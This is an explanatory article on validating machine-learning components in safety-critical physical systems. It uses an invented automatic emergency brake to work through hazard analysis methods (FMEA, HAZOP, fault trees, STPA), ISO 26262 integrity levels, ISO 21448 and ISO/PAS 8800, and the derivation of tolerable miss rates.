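# Risk assessment, testing, monitoring and domain experts in validating machine learning for safety-critical cyber-physical systems

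## Learned components in machines that can cause harm

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and drives physical actuators in a feedback loop, so each action affects what the sensors read next. Cars, aircraft, ventilators, surgical robots and chemical plants all contain such loops. According to the *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), these systems typically have to act within time limits, and their surroundings usually include people as operators, users or the object of the action (a patient, for example).

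Programmers used to write all the software in safety-critical machines as explicit rules. Engineers now build some of it from data. They take a general-purpose model, usually a neural network, and adjust its numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A part of the software built this way is called a learned component. When a wrong output can injure someone, the component's makers need good grounds for expecting few wrong outputs, and ways to limit the harm from those that still occur. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US committee chaired by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, explains why this is difficult. It covers physical machines, not chatbots, and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

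Machines can use learned components for sensing, prediction or control, and the National Academies give examples of each. A surgical robot may use one for sensing, to identify organs and instruments in the video image. An automated car may use one for prediction, to estimate where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds. The pedestrian's movement depends on social convention as well as physics. A factory robot may use one for control, to coordinate its movements. In many machines the three run in series, so an error in sensing passes into the prediction and then to the actuators.

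### An automatic brake as the worked example

An automatic emergency brake detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, adopted a standard that requires light vehicles to have such brakes and requires the brakes to work for pedestrians too. The agency expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year and prevent at least 24,000 injuries, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes litigation and a regulatory freeze that leave the rule's deadline and content in doubt.

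The calculations from here on use an invented automatic brake and round numbers. A camera sends an image ten times a second to a learned component, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian in the car's path. Hand-written code applies the brakes if the score stays above a threshold and the driver has not reacted. The maker has sold 100,000 cars with this brake. Each covers 10,000 km a year in 250 hours, so the fleet drives 1 billion km a year in 25 million hours. Engineers would say there is a demand on the brake when a pedestrian is in the path and the driver fails to brake in time. This happens once in every million kilometres, so the fleet produces 1,000 demands a year. The learned component misses 1 in 100 of them.

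### Hazard, risk and conditions of use

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. One hazard of the brake is that the car approaches a pedestrian without slowing. Another is that the car brakes hard when nothing is ahead and a lorry is close behind.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. This definition puts rare, catastrophic harms such as reactor meltdowns on the same scale as frequent, mostly moderate ones such as car crashes. No machine has zero risk, so the National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on the context, and may differ for the same aircraft in commercial and military use.

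Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Without the brake, all 1,000 demands would end in collisions, and the 10 that it misses still do. But the brake can also cause collisions. Suppose it brakes without cause once in 100,000 hours, or 250 times a year across the fleet, and one in 50 of these events leads to a rear-end collision. That adds 5, for a residual total of 15 collisions a year, not counting cases where the brake responds correctly but too late. A lower threshold on the score would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms. The best setting depends on the severity of the collisions as well as their number, since a pedestrian struck by a car is usually hurt more badly than a belted driver hit from behind.

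All these numbers hold only within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the brake, these are city roads, speeds up to 60 km/h, daylight or street lighting, and no fog or heavy snow. Something has to check whether the car is still within these conditions. If another learned component does this by looking for fog in the camera image, it will make errors too.

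### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a component or system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the system is safe and fit for its purpose in real use, including whether the requirements were the right ones. Suppose the brake's learned component is required to detect 99% of pedestrians on marked crossings. It detects 99.4% of them in a large test and passes verification. But many of the people drivers overlook step out from between parked cars, where the component detects them much less reliably, so the brake is unsafe even though every part works as built.

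Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit that causes a hazard even though the system is working as built. The car industry has a separate standard for it, ISO 21448, alongside the older ISO 26262 for faults. Regulators can also get requirements wrong. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), NHTSA corrected an error in its own test scenario for an obstructed pedestrian crossing the road.

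An automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 through a combination of errors and design choices. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered a collision that its braking system could no longer avoid. It did not brake hard because Uber's design excluded emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact. The car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected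 its performance.

The fatal Tempe crash involved both a perception error, as the National Academies note, and a gap in the requirements. Investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). A car that brakes hard from 45 mph stops in roughly three seconds, so a design that slowed for any unidentified object moving towards its lane would probably have had time to stop despite the perception error. Engineers could have verified every line of the braking code against its specification without noticing the missing requirement.

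### The conventional steps

Safety engineering tries to catch such gaps by working in a fixed order. The National Academies list eight steps for most safety-critical applications:

1. Hazard analysis: engineers identify the hazards and their causes, including failures of single components.
2. Risk assessment: they estimate the likelihood and the consequences of each hazard, and so decide which safeguards matter most.
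3. Mitigation development: they devise measures against every risk they have found.
4. Safety requirements specification: they write down what the system, its hardware and its software must achieve, and how to test each measure.
5. Design and development: they build the system to those requirements.
6. Verification and validation: they test the system and its safety measures, and may assemble the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.
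7. Maintenance and monitoring: they watch the system in service for anomalies and wear, and update it.
8. Certification and documentation: they obtain certificates where the law or the industry demands them, and record every change.

Engineers often draw the development part of this sequence as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right. The order also saves money, because an error costs far less to correct in the requirements than in a finished product.

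### Where learned components strain the steps

The sequence depends on a written requirement precise enough to build to and check against, but nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel values. The specification of a learned component is largely its training data, as the National Academies observe, and it is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will produce a response between theirs, and some learning algorithms do not reliably behave that way. The data may also specify the wrong thing. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. If the bears in the training photographs stand on snow and the dogs do not, a system can fit the data by detecting snow instead of bears.

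Engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting millions of parameters. Mathematical proofs exist for some narrow classes of disturbance, such as small changes to the pixels, but the methods do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing.

In conventional software, a wrong output on a valid input is a defect that programmers can find and remove. Training a learned component only reduces its average error over the training examples. That error rarely reaches zero, and even a perfect score on the examples would not guarantee correct outputs on new images. Some errors are therefore normal in the finished component. The National Academies contrast the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that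 existing learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

Accuracy is measured per photograph, while engineers usually count system failures per hour of operation, so comparing the two figures takes two conversions. The first is from single images to whole encounters. If the brake's component misses the pedestrian in 3% of single images and has ten images in which to find her, the chance of missing her in all ten would be 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, if the errors were independent. Because a dark coat on a dark street is dark in all ten images, the true figure could be anywhere from there up to 3%, and only tests on whole encounters can determine it. The second conversion depends on how often the brake has to work. At 1 miss in 100 demands and 1,000 demands in 25 million hours, the fleet has 4 × 10⁻⁷ missed demands per hour. That is 400 times the baseline, a much smaller gap than a comparison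 of 1% with 10⁻⁹ suggests. It is still large enough to support the committee's advice to design the rest of the system around the errors, for instance by using radar or lidar (laser ranging) to cover cases in which the camera fails.

A component's error rate also changes under distribution shift, when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. The National Academies trace this shift to three causes. The training data may omit part of the operational design domain, such as stop signs in bad weather. The data may come from a simulator that differs from the real world. The mix of cases may also change, as when a hospital that treats military veterans adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

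A change in the mix of cases can raise the miss rate even if the training data included every kind of case. Suppose 95% of the pedestrians in the brake's data are adults, whom the component misses 0.5% of the time, and 5% are children, whom it misses 10.5% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, the figure assumed above. Near a school, where half the pedestrians are children, the same component misses 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 10.5% = 5.5%, an increase that could not be predicted from the original average alone. Learned controllers are also vulnerable to changed conditions. The National Academies describe a racing drone with a learned controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second but was easily outperformed by human champions after the organisers slightly altered the track.

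How engineers should respond to an error depends on the kind of uncertainty behind it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data can reduce it. If the brake does badly on wheelchair users because the training set contained only a few, the maker can collect more images of them. Disagreement about an image between models trained separately for the same task suggests this kind of uncertainty, as does accuracy that is still rising as the training set grows. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy measurements, inconsistent labels or facts that the sensors do not capture, and more data of the same sort will not remove it. For example, more photographs will not reveal a child standing behind a parked van. A better sensor or more careful labelling sometimes helps. Where neither does, the car has to slow down in case someone is there.

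Sorting uncertainty this way still depends on having data that resemble what the machine will encounter. In an open environment such as a city street, new kinds of vehicle and new behaviour keep appearing, even within the stated conditions. A component can flag unfamiliar inputs only if its training data varied in the relevant ways, and the National Academies find that nobody can check before deployment whether they did.

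Makers of such machines therefore combine several practices. Risk assessment establishes which braking errors can hurt someone and how rare they must be. Domain experts, such as driving instructors, nurses and process engineers, know the process or its use from their work and can point to situations missing from the data. Testing looks for failures and estimates how often they occur. Monitoring continues after the sale. Mechanisms in the car trigger a safe response when the learned component becomes unreliable, and the maker studies what happens on the road.

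## Hazard analysis and the rating of risk

Engineers can only design safeguards against hazards that someone has thought of. Hazard analysis is an organised search for hazards, and engineers rate the risk of each one to decide how much effort it deserves. The four best-known search methods differ mainly in whether engineers start with a single part, a flow between parts, an accident or a command.

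### Four ways to search for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list every component, each way it could fail, and the causes of each failure and its effects on the whole machine. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect before release, then multiply the three scores into a risk priority number. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to a forward-collision braking system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, using scores from 1 to 5. A failure to switch from automatic back to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125. An attacker posing as a sensor scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 despite the same severity, and the team warns that the number can be misleading. FMEA also considers one failure at a time, so it tends to miss combinations of failures, as well as accidents in which every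 part works.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s, starts with the flows. A team of specialists combines an attribute of each flow with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late" to identify possible deviations, for example a valve that lets through too much liquid. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. For the brake's learned component, the input deviations include "no image", "late image" and "less light", and the output deviations include a score that is too high, too low or too late.

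HAZOP guide words were written for pipes and valves and do not fit every part of a learned system. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the HAZOP standard has none for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) added some while analysing an underwater robot that uses a learned object detector to find its dock. The new words include "wrong", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). They also applied guide words to the detector's development. This identified "wrong label", a cause of low accuracy that an analysis of the finished robot alone would miss and that checking the labels can prevent.

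Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues used the method in *CV-HAZOP* to find situations that make computer vision perform badly. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine vision experts worked for a year listing these situations and produced over 900 entries. One entry in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines the guide word "more" with the number of light sources. Extra lamps may leave too few shadows, which can cause errors in an algorithm that relies on them. The maker of the brake could turn this entry into a test on a brightly lit shopping street.

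HAZOP's main practical problem is that its thoroughness produces so many deviations to discuss. Twenty flows with five attributes each and seven guide words give 700. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes this combinatorial explosion and adds that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field. The results therefore depend heavily on who takes part in the analysis.

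Fault tree analysis starts with the accident. Engineers write it at the top of a diagram and work down to the events that could cause it, joining them with AND where all must occur together and with OR where one is enough. For the brake, a collision requires a situation that calls for braking AND a brake that does not act. The brake does not act if the learned component misses the pedestrian OR the camera fails OR the hydraulics fail.

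If engineers know how often each event in a fault tree occurs, they can calculate the frequency of the accident. For example, if the maker adds a radar that misses 1 pedestrian in 50, and the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, a collision requires both sensors to miss. If their misses are independent, this happens in 1/100 × 1/50 = 1 in 5,000 demands, and the fleet's 10 missed demands a year fall to 0.2. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian from both sensors in 4 of those 10, at least 4 collisions a year remain, twenty times the calculated figure. A fault tree gives misleading results when analysts overlook such shared causes, and it omits any accident that nobody thought to put at the top.

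System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed since 2004, starts with commands. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and draw the machine as a set of control loops. They then take each command in the loops and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- the controller does not give it when it is needed;
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
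- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they look for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command, including scenarios in which nothing breaks.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe accidents in which no part failed. In one, a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, therefore did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and raised engine power to stop faster, but the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. A search for failing parts would not have predicted this accident. Leveson (2026) continues this criticism in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* and argues that HAZOP and fault trees rest on assumptions about the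 causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

STPA can also miss hazards, because analysts examine only the commands they have drawn in the control diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared the ordinary method with an extended version that also models the development process and the inner functions of the learned component. The ordinary method found only some of the hazards that the extended version did, but it took less time.

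### The brake analysed twice

An FMEA of the brake goes through the camera, the learned component, the braking code and the hydraulics:

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The image freezes on an empty road | The car does not brake |
| Camera | Dirt on the lens blurs the image | The component misses more pedestrians |
| Learned component | The score is too low with a pedestrian ahead | The car does not brake |
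| Learned component | The score is too high with nothing ahead | The car brakes without cause |
| Braking code | A software fault registers a driver's reaction that never happened | The car does not brake |
| Hydraulics | Pressure is too low | The car slows too little |

For STPA, the engineers take the command "brake" and go through the four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Unsafe command | Situation | A scenario that leads to it |
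|---|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is ahead and the driver is not braking enough | The driver rests a foot lightly on the pedal, and the code is written to treat any touch as a reaction |
| Given when dangerous | Nothing is ahead and a vehicle is close behind | A shadow scores above the threshold |
| Too late | A pedestrian steps out between parked cars | The score passes the threshold when too little distance remains |
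| Stopped too soon | The car is still rolling towards the pedestrian | Hard braking tips the car's nose down, the pedestrian moves to the edge of the image and the score drops |

Both analyses include the two basic hazards, a car that does not brake for a pedestrian and a car that brakes without cause. The frozen image, the dirty lens and the weak hydraulics appear only in the FMEA. An STPA analyst could find them while looking for causes, but would have to think of them unprompted. Only the STPA includes late braking, early release and the light touch on the pedal, which can all happen when every part is working as built.

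The early release is easy to overlook because it arises from the feedback loop, in which braking changes what the camera sees. An engineer who examines only the learned component has no reason to think about the suspension.

### How many hazards each method finds

The braking study by Sulaman and colleagues found a similar overlap. One author analysed the system with STPA. Another then applied FMEA using the same documents, without reviewing the earlier results, and took about as long. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22, but only 13 were common to both. Together they identified 30 distinct hazards, and each method alone found a little over two-thirds of them.

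The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate an animal population from two catches by multiplying the sizes of the catches and dividing by the number of animals caught twice. Here 21 × 22 / 13 gives about 36 hazards, of which 5 or 6 would be on neither list. The formula assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Hazards that one analyst overlooks are probably harder for the other to find too, so the number both missed is likely to be higher.

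The two analyses also disagreed about object detection, the part that matters most for learned components. The FMEA treated the effect of its failure as a missed warning to the driver and gave it a risk priority number of 18, among the lowest in the table. The STPA rated the loss of the object-detection signal as catastrophic because the automatic brake also depends on it. With one analyst per method, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

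Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, reduced this problem by rotating people through the methods. They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees in turn on a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students wrote down software safety requirements, which the researchers pooled and counted:

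| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took longest but still produced about a tenth more requirements per minute than FMEA. Its groups used nearly all of the two hours allowed, so they might have found more with extra time. But the experiment consisted of nine group sessions with students who rated their own experience of safety analysis as low. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so they show how the pooled requirements divide among the methods, not how many hazards all three missed. A long list may also contain requirements that do little for safety.

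Leveson and Thomas write that in all comparisons STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. The braking study contradicts the claim about scenarios, since its FMEA listed 8 hazards that were missing from the STPA. The student experiment contradicts the claim about cost, at least for beginners. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out earlier comparisons of it with methods such as FMEA. Teikari, who reviewed all four methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, reports more cautiously that in some systems STPA has found faults that traditional methods ignored. The evidence favours using STPA with a component-based method such as FMEA over relying on either alone.

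### Severity, exposure and controllability

Once engineers have a list of hazards, they have to decide how strictly to guard against each. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, grades hazardous events. A hazardous event is a malfunction in a particular driving situation, such as unwarranted braking with a vehicle close behind. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains the three judgements behind the grade:

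- Severity is the harm that the event could cause, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure is how often the car is in the driving situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability is the ability of an average driver to avoid the harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Engineers add the three numbers. A sum of 10, the maximum, gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest grade. A sum of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is 6 or less, or any of the three numbers is zero, the event gets the label QM (quality management), and normal engineering practice is enough.

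Exposure refers only to the driving situation, and the rating does not take into account how often the malfunction occurs. The rating then determines how much the manufacturer must do to keep the malfunction rare.

In one hazardous event, the brake applies full force at 60 km/h on a city road with nothing ahead and another vehicle close behind. The vehicle behind may be a lorry, which could kill the people in the car, so the engineers rate severity as S3. Vehicles follow closely in city traffic every day, so they rate exposure as E4. The driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and most drivers would probably manage this in time, so they rate controllability as C2. The ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

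Exposure and controllability together describe how often an unwarranted stop ends in a collision. The earlier assumption of one collision in 50 such stops would hold, for example, if a vehicle were close behind in 20% of cases and a driver failed to prevent the crash in 10% of those.

A change of one step in any judgement changes the grade:

| Judgement | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
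|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rating | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Close following is less frequent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Injuries are severe but survivable | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Drivers cannot react in time | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

All four rows are defensible, and experts often disagree by a step, which matters in practice. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (a planned reduction in functions) for handling software errors at ASIL C. At ASIL D, the maker also needs independent parallel redundancy, a second way of doing the same job. The permitted rate of random hardware faults also falls from 100 to 10 per billion hours.

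Adding the numbers also lets a higher rating in one judgement offset a lower rating in another. An event that can kill but occurs only in a rare situation (S3, E2, C3) has the same sum as one that causes light injuries in everyday traffic (S1, E4, C3), so both are rated ASIL B. A manufacturer that regards deaths as far worse than minor injuries must account for that outside the scheme.

The controllability rating assumes that a person is driving. From automation level 3 upwards, the car drives itself and the person inside may stop watching the road, so Schildbach expects the rating to rise to C3 in general. Unwarranted braking then becomes ASIL D, as in the last row of the table. At C3, every event that can kill gets at least ASIL A, even in the rarest situation that counts (3 + 1 + 3 = 7).

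The driver's absence also affects what the car can do after a fault. ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that become safe when they switch off. For example, a faulty driver-assistance system can switch off and hand the task back to the driver. A car without a driver has to keep steering and braking after a fault until it has stopped somewhere safe.

### An intact network that misses a pedestrian

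Suppose the brake's camera, computer and hydraulics all work and the code contains no mistakes, but the learned component gives a woman in a dark coat a score of 0.2, too low to trigger braking, and the car hits her. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. The miss is arguably unintended behaviour, but a component that misses one pedestrian in a hundred still meets the maker's requirement to detect 99% of them.

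Widening the definition to include the missed pedestrian would not help much either. Engineers could give "the car does not brake for a pedestrian" a high ASIL. Under the standard, they would then work on preventing, detecting and tolerating faults, but there is no fault here to find. A second identical computer running the same network would give the woman the same score.

The industry wrote ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), for such cases. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) says the first version covered the performance limits of sensors and AI components, as well as misuse by drivers, in cars up to automation level 2. The Autoware Foundation's *Risk Assessment*, written for low-speed automated vehicles, keeps the ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 analyses separate. A brake sensor that fails belongs in the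 first, and a system that cannot detect a pedestrian in a particular environment belongs in the second.

One basic element of the analysis under ISO 21448 is the functional insufficiency, here the component's weakness with dark clothing at night. The other is the triggering condition, the feature of a situation that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, here a woman in a dark coat on a poorly lit street. An insufficiency may also lie in the specification, for example when the requirements cover only marked crossings.

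ISO 21448 divides all the scenarios a car may encounter into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult uses a marked crossing in daylight | A child steps out between parked cars, where tests have shown frequent misses |
| **Unknown** | A cyclist pushes a cargo bike across the road; nobody has tested this, but the brake would work | A worker carries a mirror that hides most of her body; nobody has thought of it, and the brake would fail |

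The maker tries to reduce the number of known and unknown unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. For known unsafe scenarios, engineers can retrain the component, add a sensor, reduce speed or narrow the operational design domain. They first have to discover the unknown ones through hazard analysis, varied testing or driving on real roads. Engineers cannot directly count the scenarios they don't know about, so a growing list of known scenarios does not prove that few unknown ones are left.

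Retraining a learned component can also make a known safe scenario unsafe. For example, retraining on children between parked cars changes parameters that the component uses for every image, so it may perform worse on adults at crossings. The maker therefore has to test the known safe scenarios again after each retraining. A similar problem arises in factories where frequent software updates change what the machines do. Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues conclude in *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems* that engineers there must repeat the risk analysis before each update, whereas they traditionally did it once before the plant started.

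### Can a learned component meet an integrity level?

Some malfunctions of the brake may have an ASIL of C or D, and the learned component is part of the software that has to meet it. The case for treating it like any other software runs as follows:

1. Nobody can test ordinary software thoroughly enough to show directly that dangerous failures are as rare as they must be.
2. The industry therefore accepts rigorous development as sufficient grounds for believing that the remaining risk is acceptable.
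3. The ASIL fixes how much rigour the developers need.
4. A learned component is software, and its developers can be equally rigorous in collecting data, training and testing.
5. So a learned component developed with the rigour of ASIL D meets ASIL D.

The first premise is widely accepted. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software errors are mistakes in specification or coding that are present from the start, and Schildbach notes that even independent teams tend to make the same ones. The second premise describes actual practice. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) call it the safety assurance principle and find it throughout the software part of ISO 26262. Morozov and colleagues report that factory engineers also develop safety-critical software under strict guidelines and then assume in the risk assessment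 that it contains no faults.

The main objection is to the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Rigour reduces risk in ordinary software because it removes mistakes, but some errors are normal even in a well-made learned component. The brake's developers could follow every prescribed method and still have a component that misses 1 pedestrian in 100. The fleet would have the same 10 missed demands a year at any ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki observe that the principle does not involve measuring error rates.

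The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, since many of the prescribed methods need a full specification or an interpretable implementation, and a neural network lacks one or both. Salay and Czarnecki assessed the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but no interpretable implementation, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector lacks both, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can apply to it. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) also finds that some of the standard's process requirements clearly cannot apply to learned software.

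Ordinary software has a record that supports relying on rigour, even though rigour does not quantify its errors either. Schildbach describes the standard as a distillation of decades of practical experience in several industries, and holds that finished systems fail far less often than its target rates. No comparable record links careful training to rare failures on the road. However, the errors of learned components are common enough to measure, so developers can supplement rigour with evidence about the error rate.

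ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report for all industries, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify the properties a safe component needs, such as robustness to changed inputs, and methods for achieving and checking them. For Class III, they cannot yet do this. The report also distinguishes uses by how directly the AI affects safety. The detector in an automatic braking system would most plausibly fall into Class II, in a use where its output directly determines whether the car brakes.

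ISO/PAS 8800, written for road vehicles, gives more detailed guidance. It covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 continues to apply to the electronics and the hand-written software. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to a learned component that estimates how much charge a battery holds. The study could leave out ISO 21448 because the component uses no complex sensors, but a pedestrian detector needs all three documents.

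According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI system from sources that include the safety requirements the vehicle's designers assigned to it, a definition of its possible inputs, and functional insufficiencies discovered in operation. For the brake, the input definition would cover lighting, clothing, distance and age, and each discovered weakness would lead to a new requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the change as a shift of attention from the implementation to the data and tools.

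This reply accepts the objection. Rigour remains necessary, but developers also have to show that the component has particular properties, including an error rate low enough for its task. The approach works best for components with a narrow task. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined language models in vehicles and found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values. Delays in a model's response also remain a problem.

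ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply a target error rate, even for a pedestrian detector. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that the standard assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and finds that nobody has done so for cars at automation level 3. The brake's developers can measure that their component misses 1 demand in 100, but they cannot tell from any of these standards whether they should have aimed for 1 in 1,000.

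## From tolerable risk to requirements on the model and its data

No standard gives the brake's developers a limit on missed pedestrians, but once someone has decided how many collisions are tolerable, the developers can calculate one by working back from the collision to the component. A collision happens only if the component misses the pedestrian in image after image until the car can no longer stop, the driver fails to react, and the pedestrian stays in the path. The accuracy figures that developers usually quote contain almost no information about these conditions.

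### Why overall accuracy says little about safety

The brake's camera takes 36,000 images an hour, and the fleet takes 900 billion a year. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every ten hours of driving, and the pedestrian is visible in ten images each time. Then 25 million images a year show a pedestrian in the path, or 1 in 36,000. A component that always returned a score of 0 would classify about 99.997% of the images correctly, but it would never trigger the brake for a pedestrian.

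The same imbalance also causes many false alarms. *Safety Through Machine Learning Applications* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of software that recognises terrorists with 99% accuracy. If one person in a million is a terrorist, the software flags about 10,000 innocent people for every terrorist it finds. If the brake's component misclassified 1% of empty images, it would falsely report a pedestrian 360 times an hour.

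Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. The component can miss a person on the far pavement many times without consequence, but missing a person 15 metres away a few times in a row can be fatal.

### Misses, false alarms and answers to the wrong question

A missed detection (false negative) is a low score when a pedestrian is in the path, and a false alarm (false positive) is a high score when nobody is there. Jacobs finds that designers of physical systems mostly prefer false alarms, because missing a threat does more harm. For example, a train driver missed a red light in 2008 and the collision killed 25 people, whereas a needless stop usually causes only a delay.

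This preference suits trains because signals keep the next train at a distance, but cars have no such protection. Suppose two cars are travelling on a motorway at 120 km/h, one second (33 metres) apart, and the first brakes at 8 m/s² because of a shadow. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. By then the gap has shrunk to 24 metres and the second car is 12 m/s (43 km/h) faster. The second driver brakes equally hard, so the speed difference stays the same until the cars collide two seconds later.

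False alarms can also do indirect harm. Jacobs reports that after a siren in Oregon wrongly announced a chemical spill in 2000, an official worried that residents might ignore the next one. Similarly, a driver may switch off an automatic brake after several needless stops.

To choose between the two errors, the maker has to give each a weight. The brake currently causes or fails to prevent 15 collisions a year, 10 from misses and 5 from false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold would halve the collisions from misses to 5 and triple those from false alarms to 15, for a total of 20. The lower threshold is still the better choice if a struck pedestrian counts as more than twice as bad as a rear-end collision. If it counts as five times as bad, the total harm falls from 55 to 40. The weight is a judgement about injuries and cannot be derived from data about the component.

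The third kind of error is a correct answer to the wrong question. Jacobs mentions an estimate of sea-level rise that left out the accelerating loss of land ice. The calculation may have been right, but people were asking a different question. The brake's component could have the same problem. It reports whether a pedestrian is in the path now, but the decision to brake depends on whether someone will be there when the car arrives. When a child runs towards the kerb, "nobody in the path" is correct in every image until it is too late to stop. Testing the component against its labels cannot reveal this error, because the labels also record only whether someone is in the path now.

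### From a tolerable rate to a permitted miss rate

Engineers can estimate how often missed pedestrians lead to harm by multiplying three numbers:

hazard rate = encounters per hour × chance of a sustained miss per encounter × chance that nothing else prevents harm

An encounter is one occasion when a pedestrian is in the car's path. A sustained miss is a run of low scores that lasts until the car can no longer stop in time.

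Suppose that one such collision in 10 million hours is tolerable for a self-driving car. The car has 0.1 encounters an hour, and its other safeguards, such as radar, fail 1 time in 10. The permitted chance of a sustained miss is then 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 encounters.

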